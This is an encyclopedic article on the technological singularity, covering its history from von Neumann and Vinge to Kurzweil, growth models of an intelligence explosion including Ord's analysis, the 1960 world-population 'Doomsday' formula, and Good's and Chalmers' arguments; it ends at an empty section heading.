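# The technological singularity: the intelligence-explosion argument, its critics, and the view that the era will be named in hindsight

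## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, above all machines more intelligent than people, changes human life so fast or so deeply that old expectations no longer hold. Writers on computing and science fiction have used the phrase since the early 1980s but have never quite agreed on what it means. Some mean an event in which machines surpass people and keep pulling further ahead. Others mean a date past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Still others mean a period of very rapid change, which might last decades, so people who argue about whether the singularity is coming are often arguing about different things.

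The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no usable value. For example, 1/x has one at x = 0, and its curve heads towards infinity as x approaches 0. In physics, the standard equations give infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that the laws of science and the ability to predict both fail there. The technological sense combines the runaway growth of the mathematical curve with the failure of prediction at the black hole's centre.

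### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of a singularity is older than the word. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and he later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people forecast technology.

The word "singularity" comes second-hand from a conversation with John von Neumann, the mathematician whose work shaped the design of early computers. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam described the conversation in a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar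 form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase does not mention intelligent machines, and it follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might some day lose its curiosity about science. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but nobody can now tell whether either man had that meaning in mind.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word "singularity" its present use. By his own account, printed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as opaque as the centre of a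 black hole. Part of his evidence came from writing fiction. He said science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge found Ulam's sentence later, while looking for precursors, and thought von Neumann had meant something slightly different. Both Vinge and von Neumann expected a future that nobody could know in advance. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann thought ordinary progress would bring it about, while Vinge thought it would come from technology creating something smarter than humans.

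The fullest statement came in a lecture at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to the superhuman intelligence that would bring it on:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
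- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Most of the debate since has been about the first route. Vinge suspected that the routes that combine humans and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans.

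Vinge used an analogy to explain why smarter minds would change the pace of everything else. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be to us roughly what we are to animals. They could also work on building still better minds, an argument Vinge took from the British statistician I. J. Good, who made it in 1965.

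Vinge also expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying much the same for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of the four routes directly depended. In 2003 Vinge reviewed the lecture and still found the range reasonable, according to his notes in a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

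The 2003 notes also distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge thought a soft takeoff would be far easier to plan for.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), in the Kurzweil Library, describes the singularity as "a future period" in which change is so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates would stay finite, he wrote, but would become so high that the curve would look vertical to people without enhanced brains. He also thought that the early stages had already begun. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps his earlier date of about 2045 and describes the singularity as a merger in which people extend their brains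 with AI and multiply their computational power millions of times over. Unlike Vinge, who describes new minds leaving humans behind, Kurzweil expects people to become those minds and sharpen their own thinking fast enough to cope.

### Three senses and three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who had argued about the singularity since the 1990s, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mixing several ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

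| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date its milestones | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds that surpass ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could foresee what they will do, so the future past that point is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
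| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has improved can improve the technology again | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools correspond roughly to the three senses of the term. The accelerating-change school treats the singularity as a period, the event-horizon school as a limit to prediction, and the intelligence-explosion school as an event. The match is only rough because some writers use more than one sense. In 1993 Vinge called the singularity an event and then defined it as the point where our models fail. Kurzweil called it a period in 2005 and an "event" in 2024.

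Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. This assumes that the world after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the event-horizon view. It also assumes that smarter-than-human minds will not change the pace of progress set by human engineers, which contradicts the intelligence-explosion view.

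One sense can also apply without the other in practice. Rapid change without superintelligence is the easier case to picture, and Vinge described it himself. If nobody ever built a superhuman mind, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He imagined splendid hardware in which nothing ever woke up, and thought people would probably remember the time as a golden age. A historian might well call such a period a singularity in the loose sense, but Vinge would not have, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential.

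A superintelligence might still be partly predictable. In a 1998 email-list debate, the programmer Hal Finney took up the common comparison of humans facing a superior mind to insects facing humans (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). A butterfly understands nothing of human affairs, but it keeps away from large animals, which helps it avoid people with nets. People might likewise foresee, in coarse terms, some of what a far greater intelligence would do without following its thoughts. Similarly, a spectator who could not guess a single move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could still have predicted that it would beat the spectator.

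Vinge's claim about prediction had softened by then. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 1998 debate he required only that the new forms of progress be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Robin Hanson, an economist and the most persistent sceptic on the list, replied that this reduced the singularity to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson complained that Vinge's opinions on how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge would not defend them. The complaint has force, because if the definition leaves out the date and the speed, 2030 could pass without a singularity and the idea would not be refuted.

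A limit to prediction also depends on who is predicting. Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that the horizon recedes as people advance, so nobody ever reaches the singularity. Vinge conceded that "horizon" would be the right word for a person who became more than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, though he allowed that people with enhanced minds "might take it in stride". His list of possible outcomes included a singularity that happens without anyone recognising it. He also recalled that when he spoke about the gentlest version, in which society and its machines grow together into one superhuman organism, an audience member said it had happened centuries ago.

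The black-hole metaphor has picked up a second meaning. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Klainerman takes "event horizon" there to mean a point of no return. Yudkowsky's event-horizon school was instead concerned with whether anyone can see what lies ahead.

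### How AI systems learn, and how they can work on AI

Most of today's leading AI systems are built on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a vast sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. After a huge number of these steps, the network can write fluently and stores much of what its training text contained. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or repairing computer code, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make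 the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

When people use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed, and it produces its answer one token at a time. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as new text, which lets the agent keep working on a long task.

Training and running a model both use compute, or processing power, meaning chips and the arithmetic they can do in a given time. Training is a large expense that comes before the model is useful. Its owner can then load the same weights onto more chips and run as many copies at once as money and electricity allow. Nobody can copy a trained human researcher this way, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion depends on this difference.

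AI research includes thinking of changes to a network or its training, writing the code, running experiments on large sets of chips and interpreting the results. It also includes preparing training data and designing new chips. An AI system does AI research when it does any of this work. Klainerman gives three examples, in order of increasing ambition. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using a learning procedure that people had designed and that never changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests each new version on programming problems, and some of the changes make it better at producing further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests improvements to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model it runs on.

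Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI systems improving AI systems, with or without human help. AlphaEvolve meets that definition. Klainerman means something stricter, a system that keeps improving itself without people, given only compute, power and data. He argues that none of his three examples comes close. Much confusion about whether self-improvement "has started" comes from switching between these two definitions.

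### The positions in dispute

Proponents of the intelligence-explosion argument believe that once machines can design better machines, each generation will build a more capable successor sooner than people could have. They expect this loop to lead rapidly to superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Sceptics answer that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that chips, electricity and experiments take time however clever the researchers are. Some, including Klainerman, also doubt that current kinds of AI systems can invent the new concepts that major scientific advances have depended on.

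Those who take the hindsight view, including several heads of AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026, expect enormous change to arrive gradually, so that each step looks fairly ordinary to the people living through it. They think later generations will look back at these years and call them the singularity.

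## Exponential growth, faster growth and growth to infinity

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation, which links how capable AI systems are to how fast they improve:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p matters most because it determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on current capability. Doubling A doubles the rate when p is 1, quadruples it when p is 2, and raises it by about 41% when p is 1/2. Economists derive p from an equation for how research produces ideas, and they disagree about its value for AI research.

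Timing successive doublings shows where each value of p leads. After every doubling, A has twice as far to go to reach the next one, but it moves 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. Suppose the first takes 24 months:

| p | Successive doublings, in months | Shape of the curve | A reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24, 48, 96, 192 | Straight line | Never |
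| 1/2 | 24, 34, 48, 68 | Quadratic | Never |
| 1 | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Exponential | Never |
| 1.1 | 24, 22, 21, 19 | Hyperbolic | About 30 years |
| 1.5 | 24, 17, 12, 8.5 | Hyperbolic | 82 months |
| 2 | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Hyperbolic | 48 months |

If p is below 1, A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A then passes every finite level before a definite date, and its graph approaches a vertical line at that date. This is singular growth, and it has a singularity in the mathematical sense, like that of 1/x at zero.

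The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out the exact solution and admitted surprise that an exponent of only 2 was enough to produce infinity. In his solution, if A starts out growing at 100% a year, the singularity is one year away for p = 2, ten years away for p = 1.1 and a hundred years away for p = 1.01. As p approaches 1, the date recedes without limit and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential.

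Hyperbolic growth is a much stronger assumption than it may sound. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even very fast exponential growth, with a doubling every two years, would take twenty years to produce the same thousandfold rise.

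### Why an exponential has no special point

A four-step proof shows that an exponential curve has no "knee", or date at which slow growth gives way to fast, though people often look for one.

1. Write the curve as A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time and A₀ is the level at date zero.
2. Pick any date s and call it "today". Today's level is A₀ × 2^(s/D).
3. The level a time t after today is A₀ × 2^((s+t)/D), which equals today's level times 2^(t/D).
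4. Divide by today's level, so that today counts as 1. The result is 2^(t/D), and s has dropped out.

Anyone who draws the curve in units of the current level therefore gets the same picture, whatever the date. Ten doublings ago, A was about a thousandth of its present level, and ten doublings from now it will be about a thousand times its present level. On a graph tall enough to show that future growth, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. The bend appears to be at the present only because the graph is scaled to the present, and a person living ten doublings earlier would have found it at their own date. Sam Altman relies on this property of smooth curves when he argues for the hindsight view.

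A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, reaches infinity at a particular date. When p is 2, the next doubling always takes half of the time left before that date, so an observer who knows the current doubling time can multiply it by two to find how much time is left.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the table above, growth jumps straight from exponential to reaching infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, showed that this jump comes from the choice of equation. He replaced kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A) and asked what each kind of growth requires.

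Super-exponential growth requires the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, to rise without limit as A rises. Singular growth also requires A to reach infinity in a finite time. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upward. Ord calls the requirement that this integral be finite the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay above zero at every level, or A stops growing.

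His main example of growth that meets only the weaker requirement is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so A is the exponential of an exponential and is finite on every date.

Under A log A, A never reaches infinity in finite time because its doubling times shrink too slowly. They follow roughly the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so a first doubling of 24 months leads to others of 12, 8 and 6. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, since 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Growth is still very fast, with 82 doublings in the first ten years multiplying A by about 5 × 10^24.

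Growth of this kind could arise if A measured the number of AI researchers, and if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from one another. Ord thinks this plausible but admits that only a narrow range of functions f(A) would produce such growth. Effects that make research harder as it proceeds could easily push f(A) outside that range. Kurzweil had reached the same equation earlier, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, and he preferred it because it does not reach infinity in finite time. He found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

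Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In economic models built on kA^p, this would count as hyperbolic growth, because every super-exponential curve in those models is a hyperbola. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and a slow stretch can be offset by a faster one elsewhere. Measurements over a limited range can therefore favour or count against singular growth, but they cannot settle the question without an assumption about growth outside that range.

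### The time each loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back immediately. In practice, a company has to train a model before the model can help build its successor. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the howl would build in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough to ignore for most purposes. In AI development the steps can last months or years, and their length, called the generation time, affects which kinds of growth are possible.

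If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is, because only finitely many loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If A starts at 1 and gains A² in each loop, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the first five loops and passes ten trillion on the sixth, but it is finite after every loop. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same start and the same unit of time, reaches infinity in the time the first loop takes. A singularity is also impossible if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum, because growth is then no faster than if every loop took the minimum time.

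Infinity becomes possible only if the generation time heads towards zero. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and A reaches infinity on a finite date exactly when both hold:

- The generation times of all the loops, added together, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- A rises without bound as the number of loops increases.

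Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Ord gives two examples. In the first, A grows extremely fast, multiplying by 2^A on every loop, while the generation time shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. There is no singularity, because those times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth loop adds only 1/n to A, but its generation time is 1/n^1.01, slightly shorter than in the first. Those times add up to about 100 units, and A becomes infinite when they run out. Halfway to that date, A would have gained only about 69, and its nearly steady progress would give no sign of the coming singularity.

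A curve becomes vertical when its gradient, the rise divided by the run, is infinite. Bigger improvements per loop increase the rise, but only shorter loops cut the run towards zero. This is why Ord thinks a feedback loop in AI research would by default produce super-exponential growth without a singularity, and why he suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### A worked example, with and without a floor

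The classic model of shrinking generation times comes from the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the pace depended on the size of the computer-science community, so that once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

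In Solomonoff's equations, the size of this community reaches infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on yearly spending. The 11.11-year figure assumes that each year's budget buys, at starting prices, a tenth of the computing power needed to match the human community. Solomonoff took the infinite result as a sign that the equations fail near that point. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and he compared the effect to a century of inventions arriving in one year.

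Ord illustrates the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes 24 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, and those after it take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The total time after each doubling is 24, 36, 42, 45 and 46.5 months. The time left until month 48 always equals the length of the last doubling, so the total approaches 48 months without passing it, and speed becomes infinite at that point.

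Now suppose that no loop can take less than one month, because chips have to be manufactured and experiments have to be run. After five doublings, at 46.5 months, computing is 32 times as fast as at the start. Without the limit, the next doubling would take about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every later one. As long as each loop still yields one doubling, growth from then on is only exponential.

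Exponential growth can still be very fast. At one doubling a month, speed rises 4,096-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the outset. How alarming the result is depends on the minimum time a loop can take. If that minimum were six months, the acceleration would end at month 42 and speed would then rise fourfold a year. If it were a year, the acceleration would end at month 36 and speed would then only double annually. It is therefore more useful to debate the real lower limits on loop time than whether growth reaches infinity.

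### How an explosion would probably unfold

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. But a hyperbola can be a good model for part of the growth, just as an exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic before it runs out of people to infect. He sketches an explosion in phases by combining a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability. The example with a one-month minimum generation time fits this pattern.

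| Phase | Cause | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research | A doubling every 24 months |
| Acceleration | AI does more of the work, and the loop gets shorter | Doublings shorten from 24 months to 1.5 |
| Machine-speed exponential | The loop has reached its minimum length | A doubling every month |
| Plateau | Capability nears a ceiling | Growth slows, and the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped |

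Only the acceleration phase is super-exponential, so a model fitted to it would predict growth incorrectly once the loop stopped getting shorter. The sequence assumes that each loop improves A by a constant factor. If the gains per loop also grew, the machine-speed phase would be super-exponential too, though it still would not reach infinity in finite time.

The plateau could come at many levels of ability. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would face problems too chaotic to predict, and a system might stop improving well before it reached those limits because of its chips, its basic design or gaps in its training data. Ord criticises the habit of assuming that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself.

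Ruling out growth to infinity does not make the process safe, and Ord does not suggest that it does. If AI made research ten times as fast while growth stayed smoothly exponential, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### What exactly goes to infinity

Everything above depends on a number called A, and nobody has agreed on what it should measure. Even the shape of past progress can depend on the scale. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where a gain of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, and it is equally correct to say that their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

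Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can change whether growth looks super-exponential, but it cannot create or remove a singularity. If the quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows more generally that if two scales rise without bound together, growth is singular on both or on neither.

The problem arises when one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its attempts at one kind of task, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month.

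| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. The number of tasks per failure follows a perfect hyperbola with p equal to 2 and becomes infinite in month ten. All that happens that month is that the system stops making mistakes. Ord uses a physics term and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it exists only because of the scale. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

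The best-known general measure of AI progress behaves in a similar way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. Time horizons have grown exponentially or faster in recent years. A model with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability at any length, but it might still learn too slowly from new experience or lack other abilities that the test leaves out. Ord also doubts that such a measure could drive a runaway loop, since it tracks how long a system can keep going and not how fast it works.

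Models that let A stand for computing efficiency avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, but they describe only what Ord calls a "labour explosion", in which minds of the same quality do more and more work on the same chips. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI systems could use some of that labour to build better minds. Even unlimited efficiency would not guarantee ability at every task. A great deal of recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, and extra computing power might help much less where no such check exists.

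### The forecast of an infinite population

World population raises no problem of measurement, because everyone agrees on how to count people. It also supplies the most famous case of a hyperbola with a date attached. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to a formula in which t is the year:

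N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's typical error was about 7%. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors chose the date Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also his birthday, and many readers took the article as a joke with a serious point.

The formula assumes the same kind of feedback that drives an intelligence explosion. Fruit flies in a bottle breed more slowly as they crowd one another, but the paper argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population finds better ways to support itself and grows faster. The formula makes the growth rate per person rise almost in proportion to the number of people, which corresponds to a p of about 2.01 in the growth equation.

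The formula did well for decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. It then failed completely, giving more than 25 billion people by 2020, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the population now at about 8.3 billion.

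The growth law stopped holding about thirty years before the population fell behind the formula. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the article appeared, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports. The population did not fall behind the formula until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In 1963 the formula implied growth of only about 1.6% a year, so the actual population grew faster and built up a surplus. In 1975 there were about 4 billion people, where the formula gives 3.6 billion. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby could still publish a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", more than two decades after the growth law had stopped holding.

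The feedback stopped because people began to have fewer children. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities among the causes. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound, but the authors mistook a temporary phase of history for a permanent law.

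Demographers at the time raised a different objection, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is another form of Ord's point about generation time. The nine-month limit was real, but the formula's doubling time does not fall that low until the middle of 2025, when the formula gives a population of about 120 billion. The hyperbolic growth ended much earlier, at between five and six billion people, because the feedback itself changed.

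Later work also narrows the period in which the hyperbola held. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko examined data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population growth was exponential at first, doubling the population about every 1,400 years, then gradually became super-exponential, and accelerated again around 1700. Growth was hyperbolic only in this last period. In a talk, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he calculated that this hyperbola would reach infinity in 2030.

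Thorstad concludes that a record of accelerating growth is no evidence that the growth will last, and that advocates of a singularity need a separate argument that it will. The population case cannot show that AI progress will slow, since laboratories do not face the choices that led families to have fewer children. It does give a sense of how far hyperbolic growth would have to continue to produce the machines advocates expect. The formula has the population growing about ninefold between 1700 and 1993, or a little over three doublings. Thorstad notes that most advocates have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings.

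## The intelligence-explosion argument from Good to Bostrom

The growth equations show what happens if each improvement in machine intelligence speeds up the next. The classic argument for expecting this comes from one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

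Good had sketched the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he suggested teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it for a better one. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer on the design. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's large neural networks. He also added the proviso, which Vinge quoted in 1993, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

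Good's paragraph leaves out several of the premises it depends on. With those supplied, the argument has seven steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any person can, and so a better one than itself, since people designed it.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn (unstated).
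5. The gains do not shrink away as the process repeats (unstated).
6. The machines have the means to build what they design, and they do build it (unstated).
7. Machine intelligence therefore rises far beyond human intelligence.

Step 4 resembles step 3 but needs a further assumption, that a more intelligent designer can always produce a more intelligent design. Good's definition compares machines only with people, so it guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine can outdo its human designers, but not that the next machine can outdo the first as a designer. He took step 4 for granted elsewhere in the paper when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

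Step 5 matters because endless improvements can add up to very little. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. If every gain were instead 10%, the forty-ninth machine would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

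Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the premise they denied. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and he qualified all four with the phrase "absent defeaters":

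1. Machines will reach the level of AI "before long".
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow "soon after".
4. Machines will therefore reach AI++ "before too long".

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which are far looser time frames than Good's or Vinge's. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

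Chalmers supported the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, he accepted that the evolution of intelligence might have taken extraordinary luck. Intelligent beings would find that it had happened on their own planet however rarely it happened elsewhere, so their existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

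The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation on its own is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

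The third premise corresponds to Good's intelligence explosion. Let AI1 be the first system more intelligent than any human, and let δ (delta) be the margin by which it surpasses its creator. Each later system in the series must surpass its own creator by at least δ. If every system in the series can create the next, and if enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence follows by mathematical induction.

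The argument then depends on whether each system can create the next one. Chalmers based this step on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only until that system reaches superintelligence. If δ is a 10% gain and superintelligence means a hundredfold one, that takes about fifty generations.

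Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller gains may reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a system counts as the next one only if it exceeds the previous one by the margin δ. This is correct, but the worry remains as a doubt about whether the next system can exist. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

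The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters, such as a lack of interest or deliberate prevention, were the most likely. The machines themselves could be reluctant, and Good had already mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one.

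A believer can reply that one AI+ system with a strong wish to create successors would be enough for an explosion. Chalmers granted this only if that system came first, since otherwise other AI+ systems might block it. He was also unsure that governments would stop such research. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the United States would not, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

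Counting resource shortages as defeaters weakens the conclusion, because a critic who thinks chips or electricity will run short can accept all three premises and still expect no explosion. Chalmers conceded that the distinction between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, since a resource shortage could count as either. He thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+, but he gave no estimate.

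### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

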